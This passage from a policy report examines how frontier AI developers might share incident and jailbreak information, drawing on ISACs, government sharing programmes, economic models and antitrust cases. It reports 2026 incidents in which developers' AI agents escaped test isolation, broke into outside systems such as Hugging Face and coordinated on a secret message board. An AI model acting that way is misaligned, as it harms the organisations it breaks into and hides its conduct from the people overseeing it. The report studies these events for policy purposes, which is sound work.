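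Membership is weaker evidence that the centres prevent attacks, because a bank might join to reassure its regulator or insurer, or because its security staff like the conferences. Growth has also been uneven. FS-ISAC lost money every year from 2018 to 2021, its revenue fell by almost a fifth between 2019 and 2021, and its liabilities exceeded its assets at the end of 2020. Its recovery shows that a centre with thousands of members can survive several bad years. By the end of 2024 it had built up $21 million in net assets.

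The available figures on the volume of sharing come from the centres themselves. IT-ISAC advertises more than 250 "playbooks" on the methods of particular attackers and a tracker with more than 10,000 reports of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. These products are useful, but the figures do not show how much of the material came from members, since the centre's analysts could have collected much of it elsewhere. H-ISAC told prospective members that joining would give them a department of "over 4,000 Global analysts". That is the number of people who could send an alert, and probably far fewer regularly do.

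In a 2025 post, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC opposed a separate government-backed centre for AI. It conceded that people had until recently seen ISACs as ineffective, but argued that they had since proved their worth, because policymakers now respond to any gap in information sharing by proposing another ISAC. Those proposals are good evidence that the model is popular with policymakers, but they could be copying it because it is familiar and cheap for the government rather than because it works.

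The most useful missing figure is the proportion of members that contribute, which appears in neither FS-ISAC's operating rules nor its tax return. FS-ISAC should be able to calculate it, because it collects data on how members use its platforms and looks at people's sharing activity when they apply to join a regional threat committee. Considering sharing activity in applications also gives analysts a small incentive to contribute, since committee members have influence over the sector's threat level.

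The number of members that send original reports matters a great deal for comparing ISACs with the Forum. If 50 large banks supplied most of FS-ISAC's original reports, the centre would depend on those banks even though thousands of other members paid dues. An outside auditor with access to the submissions could find out how many members had sent at least one original report in the past year and how many recipients had acted on those reports. Without that evidence, the ISACs' record shows that firms will pay for a sharing centre for decades, but not how much harm the sharing prevents.

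### How the Forum compares

Each dues share below is the centre's highest published fee divided by its 2024 revenue. The Forum's share is calculated as if its six members pay equal fees, which the Forum has not confirmed.

| | Forum | FS-ISAC | Health-ISAC | IT-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 | More than 5,000 | At least 141 (estimate) | 160 to 420 (estimate) |
| Annual revenue | $3 million (FY2025) | $50.9 million (2024) | $13.7 million (2024) | $1.7 million (2024) |
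| Largest possible dues share | About 17% | Unknown | About 0.7% | About 1.5% |
| Type of information | Flaws in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks, fraud, physical threats | Cyber and physical threats | Cyberattacks, vulnerabilities, countermeasures |
| Typical source of harm | Attackers, malicious users or a member's own model | Outside attackers and fraudsters | Outside attackers | Outside attackers |
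| Staff authority | Not disclosed | Check and distribute reports, with the sender controlling its name and further sharing | Terms do not separate staff from board | Distribute reports, with a power to withhold them to prevent substantial harm |

The first big difference is that the centres split their costs among many more firms than the Forum does. If one Forum member left, the Forum could lose a sixth of its budget. If the largest company in Health-ISAC left, the centre would lose $95,000, less than a quarter of what it pays its chief security officer. FS-ISAC's top rate is unknown, but a bank would have to pay about $8.5 million a year to cover the same share of FS-ISAC's budget as a Forum member probably covers of the Forum's. The Forum cannot easily copy this arrangement by lowering its fees, because few firms develop frontier models.

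Anonymous reports are also harder to trace in a large membership than among the Forum's six firms, because they could have come from any of several thousand institutions. But having more members increases the risk of leaks. FS-ISAC can limit this risk by sending sensitive reports to smaller groups, though fewer banks then benefit from the warning.

Control of these centres is less widely spread than their funding. Members in the top five tiers elect FS-ISAC's board, and Gold members run IT-ISAC while apparently providing less than a fifth of its money. IT-ISAC could lose any single Gold member's dues without much trouble, but its managers would still have to answer to a board made up of Gold members.

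The second big difference is who causes the harm. Bank A was the victim of a crime, and every other bank has an interest in stopping the same criminals. Bank A's report reveals that an employee opened a fake invoice, but this is a common mistake and the alert doesn't name the bank. Health-ISAC's *2024 Annual Report* likewise lists attackers' methods and indicators of compromise first among what members share.

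ISAC members sometimes share their own failures. FS-ISAC invites reports of data breaches and lessons learned from incidents, which can show that a bank's defences were poor. IT-ISAC is closer to the AI case because some of its members make software that other companies use, and a vulnerability in that software is the maker's own mistake. But someone outside the company usually has to exploit the flaw before it does damage.

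The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was different, because OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. The closest equivalent in banking would be for Bank A's payment software to malfunction and empty accounts at Bank B, with no criminal involved. To report this, Bank A would have to describe harm it had caused to a fellow member, which might sue. FS-ISAC's list of what to share mostly covers attacks, fraud and physical disruption, and doesn't specifically include this kind of event. The ISACs are therefore a good precedent for sharing jailbreaks and the identities of attackers, but they give much less reason to expect that a developer would report what its own model had done.

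## What competitors share and what they withhold

A developer that describes a failure to firms competing for the same customers helps those firms, and in a voluntary scheme none of them has to share anything in return. Economists began studying this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Two early models give different results, mainly because their assumptions about customers differ.

### Why firms may free-ride

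Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. A breach would cost a firm a fixed amount, L. The probability of a breach, P, falls as the firm spends more on its own security (x) and as it receives knowledge that the other firm paid for (y). Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The amount y is the other firm's spending multiplied by the fraction of its knowledge that it shares. Each firm chooses x to minimise its total expected cost:

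Expected cost = P(x, y) × L + x

It therefore keeps spending until one more dollar on security reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm improves a firm's security as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Firm A and Firm B would each spend $90 million alone, and that an enforceable agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends only $60 million and is as secure as before, because it gets $30 million worth of knowledge from the other.

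Gordon and colleagues also found cases where sharing led firms to cut spending so much that breaches became more likely. In one numerical example, sharing reduces a firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and raises its probability of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose. But the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the sharing group. This omission matters for AI developers because Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were both outsiders.

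The agreement starts to unravel when each firm can choose how much to share. The table continues the invented example:

| | Firm B shares half | Firm B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares half | A spends $60m, B spends $60m | A spends $90m, B spends $45m |
| Firm A shares nothing | A spends $45m, B spends $90m | A spends $90m, B spends $90m |

If Firm A stops sharing while Firm B continues, B pays for all its own security, and half of what it learns still goes to A. Firm A saves $15 million by withholding, and Firm B has the same incentive. Once B withholds too, A pays $90 million whether or not it shares, so even a small cost of writing reports would stop it sharing. Gordon and colleagues concluded that neither firm shares unless something else rewards it, so the entire saving from sharing is lost.

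One proposal is for the host to charge each member for breaches at the other members, minus a fixed subsidy. If everyone shares fully and spends the right amount on security, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. Each member would then care about other members' breaches as much as its own. However, the host would need to verify every loss and know how likely each firm was to suffer one. The Frontier Model Forum also seems unlikely to charge Google for a breach at Meta.

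The little evidence available in 2003 was consistent with this pessimism. In a 2002 survey by Hulme that Gordon and colleagues cited, about 48% of respondents said their companies told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said they told an ISAC. But many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC, and most ISACs were only a few years old.

### When customers reward sharing

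Gordon and colleagues assumed that a firm gains no business when its rival suffers a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, let customers move between two firms with similar products. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in security (t) and what fraction of its security information to share (s), and then sets its price. These choices change the demand for Firm A's product as follows:

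Change in A's demand = tA − (k × tB) + (d × tB × sB) − gA

Customers like Firm A's own investment, tA, but some leave for Firm B when B invests more, and k measures that loss. Customers also trust A more when it learns from B, and d measures that gain. The last term, gA, is the business A loses when information it has shared leaks. This loss grows as A shares more and shrinks as B shares more, because a leak about B sends some customers to A.

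Firm A's own sharing appears only in the leak term, so A benefits from it only indirectly, through prices. When A shares more, demand for B's product grows and B raises its price, which lets A charge more too. Gal-Or and Ghose found that if d is positive and k is small, more sharing or investment by one firm leads the other to do more of both. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain from avoiding a price war. This is mildly encouraging for the Forum, whose members sell similar models.

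The result depends heavily on d. If customers react badly to sharing, d is negative and two similar firms share nothing. Customers also have to know that firms share. The Forum doesn't publish how much each member contributes, so a member that sends nothing can gain as much reputation as one that sends a lot. Customers could therefore reward a developer for joining without giving it any reason to contribute.

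Sharing also becomes less attractive when security costs rise with sales. Firm A's help then lets Firm B spend less on security for each sale, so B can cut its prices. Some AI safeguards, such as a filter that screens every prompt, probably have costs like this.

Gal-Or and Ghose also compared three ways of deciding how much to share. Firms share least when each maximises its own profit. A host that maximises its members' joint profit gets them to share more, but still less than would be best for society, because it ignores the benefits to consumers. If that applies to AI, the members of a member-funded host would share too little even if the host served them perfectly.

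### A rule for a single report

Neither model covers a firm reporting harm that it caused to someone else. A simple rule with invented numbers can illustrate why that case is harder.

A firm shares an incident report when the reports it expects to gain by sharing are worth more to it than the effort of preparing its own plus the expected harm from leaks, liability and embarrassment. If it would receive the other firms' reports anyway, it gains nothing by sharing and does better as a free rider.

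| | Jailbreak used by outsiders | Breach caused by the firm's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 50% × $200,000 = $100,000 | 50% × $1 million = $500,000 |
| Preparing the report | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Leaks and embarrassment | 2% × $1 million = $20,000 | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 |
| Liability | Close to zero | 5% × $20 million = $1 million |
| Total cost | $40,000 | $1.6 million |
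| Decision | Share | Withhold |

In the jailbreak case, Firm A sees a 50% chance that sharing its report will bring it another firm's report, worth $200,000, that it would not otherwise get. Writing its own report takes some staff time, and a leak would be only mildly embarrassing because every developer deals with jailbreaks. Firm A expects to come out $60,000 ahead.

In the other case, Firm A's agent has broken into another company. Similar accounts from other developers would be worth five times as much to Firm A as a jailbreak report. But its own report could help the victim win a lawsuit, and Firm A could lose customers if the report leaked. Firm A therefore withholds it, without taking into account the $10 million it might have saved the other five developers.

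If the host and the law can reduce both 5% risks to 1%, the total cost falls to $400,000, and Firm A changes its decision and shares. Some legal protection already exists. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes an antitrust exemption and protection against lawsuits, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). However, a law about cyber threats may not cover a report that a firm's own model misbehaved.

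Sending rivals the technical details of the Hugging Face break-in would also have harmed OpenAI less once it had publicly disclosed the incident, because much of the embarrassment had already happened. Gal-Or and Ghose's leak term suggests that one firm's disclosure also makes disclosure less damaging for the next. That may be part of why similar incidents at other developers came to light so quickly, although those developers also had a better idea of where to look.

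### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a voluntary US government programme that CISA has run since 2016. It passes machine-readable indicators of compromise between federal agencies, companies, local governments, ISACs and foreign partners. Because AIS is free and deals with outside attackers, the rule predicts that many organisations would join and share.

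Many joined at first, but participation later fell sharply. The annual figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office. The last column also includes defensive measures, such as ways to block an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
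|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. But about half the participants had already left by the end of 2021, so the lack of promotion after May 2022 can't explain most of the fall.

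Free riding doesn't explain the departures well either, because a free rider would stay and keep taking the information. The return from taking part had fallen, and the organisations that left apparently thought the feed wasn't worth even the small effort of receiving it. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality. CISA said that commercial products now met most organisations' needs and that security staff wanted more context rather than more volume.

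The record of who supplied the indicators shows clearer signs of free riding. When about half the participants left in 2021, volume fell by only 18%, which suggests that most of those who left had contributed little. Volume then collapsed in 2022, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. The 2024 recovery came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants, so AIS depended on a single contributor that paid it nothing.

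AIS is a much weaker test of whether competitors withhold information from each other, because most participants were not rivals and the most damaging departure was by a government agency. It therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would hide a failure from Google. The private participants the inspector general interviewed found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave any feedback, which is too few to establish how useful the programme was.

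The future of AIS is uncertain. It cost about $1 million a month to run in 2025. CISA said that year that it had no near-term plans to close AIS and expected to finish evaluating the program's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, but no result appears to be public. CISA plans to integrate AIS into a broader service called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) noted that the 2015 law behind AIS has lapsed twice. Congress has extended the law to 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a bill that would renew it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

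### Why six developers might share more

The firms in Gordon and colleagues' model interact only once, while the Forum's members can expect to deal with each other for years. In the invented example, Firm A saves $15 million in the year it stops sharing. If Firm B responds by never sharing again, Firm A pays an extra $30 million in every later year. Firm A then gains from withholding only if it values a dollar next year at less than about 33 cents today.

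Reciprocity works only if members notice when a firm withholds information. In a group of six, members can probably tell if one of them never reports a jailbreak, since every developer finds some. But they cannot easily distinguish a firm that hides its own model's failures from one that has none to report. Anonymous reporting also makes free riders harder to spot, although the host's staff could privately count each firm's reports. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust, but it has not published evidence that members press a silent firm to contribute.

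There is more evidence that confidentiality encourages sharing. Since signing the agreement, the Forum's members have exchanged unpublished jailbreaks, and three of them have reportedly shared information about distillation. The agreement also gave them legal safeguards and a working channel, so it isn't clear how much of this sharing was due to confidentiality.

A host can also lose this trust quickly. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties with the government-sponsored reporting centre CERT in 2003. The company claimed that CERT had given third parties, including potential competitors, details of vulnerabilities the company had reported.

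Shared reputation could also encourage developers to help each other. If the public blames the whole industry for one firm's accident, as it might after an accident at a nuclear plant, each firm has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. But a firm might instead gain customers from a rival's accident, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, and it is unclear which effect is stronger for AI developers. Some evidence suggests that developers share the political consequences. When the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents in October 2026, it addressed developers in general, not only those whose models had misbehaved. Shared consequences give members a reason to warn each other privately about a dangerous flaw, but also to keep the public from hearing about it.

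## Whether non-members can take part

Most of the people who could use a warning about a frontier model work outside the Frontier Model Forum's six member firms. The Forum's founding mandate was to share safety information among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", but so far only members are known to use its confidential channel.

### Who is outside the Forum

The non-members most similar to the members are other developers of large models, such as xAI, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. They matter because an attacker needs only one model that answers. If Firms A, B and C all block the nerve-agent cipher from the earlier example, the attacker can try it on the model of a fourth developer, who may never have heard of the cipher.

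xAI already has some contact with the members. On 29 September 2026 it signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and all six agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's reported terms cover internal controls and outside audits. They do not include exchanging jailbreaks or incident reports, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

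Chinese laboratories are much harder to include, because members use the channel partly to catch them copying American models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI confirmed it shares information about this copying through the Forum, and pointed to its memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. If DeepSeek could read everything in the channel, it would learn how members detect copying. But members would still be safer if DeepSeek fixed its worst jailbreaks. Most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them.

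Sites that host downloadable models also matter, because a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A hosting site could withdraw a dangerous version or warn its users if someone told it about the problem. Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, was also the victim of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Victims mainly need prompt notice of what happened to their own systems, while possible future victims need general warnings. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

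Independent researchers find flaws that developers miss, and the Frontier Model Forum already supports some of them. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, the AI Safety Fund, which it now manages, awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. Funding researchers is different from giving them access to the members' reports.

Governments are also outside, although many developers have their own voluntary channels to US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. An agency can learn through these channels what one firm has seen, but it would have to combine several firms' accounts itself to notice a shared problem. Meserole argued that recent advances in AI's hacking abilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised policymakers, but that few of them knew about the trend.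 That is a good argument for giving governments a regular industry-wide summary.

### What the Forum asks of a member

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a 2024 version, gives three criteria for joining. The first is the ability to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The second is a track record of safety, for which a firm must:

- publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
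- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

The third criterion is a commitment to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its work financially for at least three years. The Forum listed the same three criteria in shorter form in its latest annual report.

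The capability test for membership is fairly generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best model available came out in June, a smaller developer that releases a weaker one in October still meets the test, provided its model beats everything that was already in wide use the previous October. The developer can show this on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to include more firms that could contribute.

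The safety criterion probably excludes more developers. It is a sensible condition for sharing working jailbreaks, because a firm with no safety process might not protect them or use them well. But it also excludes the developers with the weakest safeguards, who most need the warnings and whose failures could teach the members something.

The financial criterion rules out almost everyone except large companies. If the annual fee is about $500,000, as the Forum's revenue suggests, a new member commits to about $1.5 million. xAI could easily pay that, but most university research groups and town governments could not. A hosting site might be able to pay and still fail the first criterion, unless the Forum counted distributing other companies' models as deploying them.

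The Forum has enlarged its membership only once, when it admitted Amazon and Meta.

### Whether the expansion pilot began

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It did not give a start date, name the companies or say whether they would have to meet the membership criteria. It also planned to build separate channels with governments and others "as needed", and to share tools that are too sensitive to publish.

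There is no public sign that the pilot has begun. In May the Frontier Model Forum was still "working to expand" the arrangement and described the sharing among its six members as a first step. Meserole mentioned no outside participant in testimony in June. On 10 September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed several briefs from that summer but no announcement about the pilot.

This is reasonably good evidence that no outside developer had formally joined by September, since the Forum would want credit for keeping its promise, though a new participant might have asked for secrecy while the lawyers finished their work. The Forum was still designing and introducing protocols for sharing among its six members in the year after they signed their agreement, so a seven-month delay in adding outsiders would not be surprising.

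Some of the legal questions could be harder for non-members. Export controls, on which Meserole wanted clearer guidance, are more likely to matter when sharing with Mistral or DeepSeek than with xAI, because the information would go to a foreign company.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may not solve the problem either. Its membership rules are undecided, and the planners do not expect its first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-model developers, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which recounts The Information's reporting. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers without a say in the standards. By contrast, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, started with 37 members, including Hugging Face and SpaceX, according to Raj's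 *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*.

### Four kinds of inclusion

"Taking part" can mean receiving alerts, submitting reports, seeing the full pool of members' information, or voting on how the host is run. A host can offer any of these without the others. The table shows how each one applies to Firm A's report about the nerve-agent cipher.

| Kind of inclusion | What the outsider could do | Main risk | Main cost |
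|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving alerts | Learn that enciphered requests can defeat some filters, and test its own | Members stop paying for warnings that others get free | Writing a version that is safe to send out |
| Submitting reports | Tell the host about a similar trick it has found | False or malicious reports | Staff to check each report and reply |
| Seeing the full pool | Read Firm A's original report and every other member's | Leaks, and rivals learning about each other's models | Secure systems, contracts and vetting |
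| Voting | Help decide who gets warnings and what the host publishes | Members send less to a host they no longer control | Time, and access to confidential information |

Giving alerts to non-members for free creates a free-rider problem. Suppose a firm pays $500,000 a year for a membership it values at $800,000, half for the alerts and half for the detailed reports and contact with other members' engineers. If the host then gives everyone the same alerts, the firm could quit and lose only $400,000 of value while saving the $500,000 fee.

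The host can reduce this problem by making the free alerts less detailed. If they are worth half as much as the members' alerts, leaving costs the firm $600,000, so it stays. Delaying the free alerts would have a similar effect, but is dangerous when attackers are already using the flaw. Members also benefit when outsiders act on an alert, because a disaster involving xAI's model could bring new restrictions on all of them. This makes free safety alerts easier to justify than most free services to competitors.

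Submissions from outsiders carry less risk, because the host can accept a report without revealing anything in return. The host would still have to check each report, since anyone can claim to have a jailbreak and a rival could send false reports to waste the members' time. An AI host could register researchers in advance, much as FS-ISAC validates its senders. Researchers would also want to know whether anyone had fixed the flaw and when they could publish. If the host expected them to stay silent for as long as a member wanted, many would probably go straight to the press.

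Giving outsiders access to the full pool is much riskier. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking something important in a given year, and that leaks at different firms are independent. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. Adding 20 outsiders raises it to about 40%. Outsiders might be more or less careful than this, but each one adds some risk, and Firm A bears most of the damage if its report gets out. Members would probably respond by contributing less to the pool.

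An outsider could vote without seeing every report, but would find it hard to supervise the host without seeing some of them. A few outside votes would let someone with no product to protect ask why the host had not sent a warning, and members would still hold a majority on the Forum's board, which has six directors.

### What the Forum already gives outsiders

The Forum has some experience sharing sensitive material beyond its members. Its biosecurity working group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member firms. These meetings informed a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted expert networks, and private. The same approach could work for incidents. In the cipher case, the public might learn that a developer had fixed a jailbreak, trusted outsiders might learn that it involved enciphered chemistry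 questions, and only members would get the working prompt.

Outsiders already use some material paid for by the research fund. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a grant to build a test with 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them relevant to both medicine and weapons. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can now get the questions. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons, but had to wait for a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

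These projects show that the Forum can support careful sharing with selected outsiders. But they are an easier case than incident reports, because researchers designed the tests for wider use from the start and nothing in them reveals that a particular member's safeguards failed.

### How other hosts have included outsiders

The ISACs have mostly dealt with small organisations by letting them join for a low fee, receive warnings and submit reports like other members. The Forum has no known equivalent, although it could create a cheaper, non-voting class of membership. A low fee would bring in Mistral or a hosting site more easily than researchers and victims, who usually have only one report to submit.

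Organisations that pay nothing have been fully included only when someone else has provided the funding. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments in the United States, offered free membership while the federal government helped to fund it. After that funding ended in 2025, the non-profit that runs it, the Center for Internet Security, introduced membership fees. A small town with one part-time IT worker may be among the first to drop out, and Meserole described this kind of target as especially exposed. Automated Indicator Sharing is still free because the federal government pays for it.

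The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2017, is a possible model for sharing a pool without exposing all of its contents. Its members share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. A platform can compare new uploads with these hashes and recognise a known video without receiving a copy from the company that found it first.

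Hashes would be less useful against jailbreaks, because an attacker can change a prompt's hash by changing a few words, and the jailbreak can still work. A shared classifier would recognise more variations, but an attacker who obtained it could test prompts against it until one went undetected. The host could avoid this by keeping the classifier on its own servers and letting non-members send suspicious prompts to it. Non-members would then have to trust the host, and perhaps its members, with their users' messages.

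### Whether rivals can lawfully keep each other out

The main American precedent on rivals that pool information and exclude a competitor is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news and supplied each other with stories. Its bylaws barred members from giving that news to non-members.

The bylaws also let members make it hard for their own competitors to join. AP's board could admit a newspaper without an entry fee if it competed with no existing member. If the applicant competed with a member and that member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of everything that members in its city and part of the market had paid AP since 1900. The government sued in 1942 after AP refused to admit the *Chicago Sun*, a new rival to the *Chicago Tribune*,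 which was a member.

The Supreme Court ruled against AP by five votes to three. It held that the bylaws restrained trade because they let members block newspapers for being competitors. The Court did not accept AP's defence that a rejected newspaper could buy news from other agencies, because being shut out of the largest agency could still seriously harm a newspaper.

Under the remedy, AP could still charge its members and set conditions for joining, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member. If the same principle applied to the Forum, xAI would have a claim to fair consideration on the same terms as others, but not to free alerts.

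The Forum's published criteria look much safer legally than AP's bylaws. They concern capability, safety and willingness to contribute, and none of them gives a member a veto over its rivals. The Forum also has a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks from a firm that cannot keep them secure. The legal risk would come from how the board applied the criteria. If xAI met all three and the directors, who work for its competitors, rejected it anyway, the case would look more like AP's. Lawyers would then want to see the unpublished bylaws and any emails about the decision.

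Even then, xAI might lose. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed to compete. The Forum's members include several of the largest AI developers, which helps xAI's argument. But xAI already sells its models without the Forum's warnings, so it would struggle to show that it needs them to compete. Its argument would be stronger if large customers started requiring Forum membership, or if the shared information about distillation gave members a significant commercial advantage.

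The AP case is much less helpful to other outsiders. A researcher, a town government or the Philadelphia police department does not compete with OpenAI, so it could not easily argue that exclusion from the Forum harmed competition. Antitrust law might eventually help another developer join, but a victim's right to a warning would have to come from a contract or a different law.

### Which kinds of inclusion have lasted

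Dues-funded hosts have let organisations receive alerts and submit reports for many years, but mainly those that pay at least a small fee. FS-ISAC, for example, sends alerts to thousands of small institutions, which can also submit reports. People outside these hosts' membership usually get information only when the sender allows it.

Voting is limited even among paying members, since FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC both favour higher-tier members. The record therefore gives little reason to expect a host funded by six AI developers to voluntarily share control with researchers or victims.

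The evidence is weakest for giving non-payers full access, because the government paid for it in both American examples. A dues-funded AI host would probably have to find a similar sponsor or limit outsiders to edited alerts. It could start accepting reports from outsiders much sooner. The Forum could open a channel for researchers and victims without showing them any members' reports, and would need a few staff to read the submissions.

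## Whether an industry host can publish unwelcome findings

A host that accepts reports from researchers and victims will sometimes learn that one of its members caused the harm. It then has to decide whether to tell the other members, tell the public or keep quiet. In 2026 several developers' own AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and these incidents are a good test of what a member-funded host could have published.

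### Alerts, lessons and findings of fault

A host can publish three different things about one event. Suppose Firm A hires a testing company to measure how well a new model can hack. The test environment should have no internet connection, but someone leaves one open, and the model breaks into a real online shop. Firm A reads the logs three months later and tells the host.

| Publication | What the host might write | What readers could do | Who could stop it |
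|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | "Check whether your sealed test environments can reach the internet." | Close the same gap | Firm A |
| Anonymised lesson | "One developer missed a break-in for three months because nobody read the test logs." | Change how they run tests | Firm A, or lawyers who think the details identify it |
| Finding of fault | "Firm A left a connection open and missed the break-in for three months." | Hold Firm A responsible | Firm A, the host's lawyers and its board |

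Firms send technical alerts fairly willingly, because an alert describes a flaw and not anyone's conduct. In early July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service that its agents had misused. By 8 July it had told JFrog, the company behind the software, about one of the flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days later. At a security conference on 5 August, four weeks after the alert, OpenAI first revealed that the agents had been coordinating on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

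Anonymised lessons are harder to write, because a host that removes too much detail may lead readers to fix the wrong thing. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, each disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions during a security test. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them, Anthropic's used a connection that had been left open, and AISI had given its agent internet access on purpose. A lesson that read "agents are escaping from test environments" would have been true of OpenAI, doubtful for Anthropic and false for AISI. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warned company lawyers that treating the three incidents as one problem would lead to the wrong remedy.

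A finding of fault requires the most evidence because the host has to establish who did what, and the developer and the victim may disagree. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in. A host would have needed both companies' logs to settle the matter, and Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum.

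### Who can stop a finding

Firm A has the first and easiest chance to block publication, because it can keep the break-in to itself or report it under a label that bars the host from publishing it.

This veto is weaker when someone else sends the report. If the online shop notices the break-in and tells the host, the shop controls that information and can agree to publication. Firm A can still refuse to hand over its logs, which may leave the host unable to prove anything. The weaker veto is a good reason for a host to accept reports from outsiders, even if it never shows them members' reports.

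In the Anthropic case, though, the victims could not have reported anything. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until the company told them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

A host's lawyers would have to consider whether a published finding could become evidence in a case over unauthorised computer access, and whether the named firm could sue the host if the finding was wrong. Mondaq's article noted that US laws against such access may be relevant to both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents. Hugging Face had reported its break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face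 would withdraw its complaint.

The board could also block publication. At the Forum, one of the six directors would work for the firm at fault, and without published bylaws it is unclear whether that director would have to be recused. The other five could outvote their colleague, but they might be reluctant to do so because the next finding could concern their own employers.

A member-funded host would probably find it easier to blame an outside company than a member. Anthropic's incidents all involved Irregular, a company that helped run its tests. Anthropic named Irregular and said a misunderstanding between them had left internet access open. It also said that both companies could have prevented the break-ins, and that it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its own. A host with Anthropic on its board and Irregular outside its membership might put more of the blame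 on Irregular. Other developers could benefit from a warning about a testing company they all use, but the host should let that company reply before sending the warning.

### How the 2026 break-ins became public

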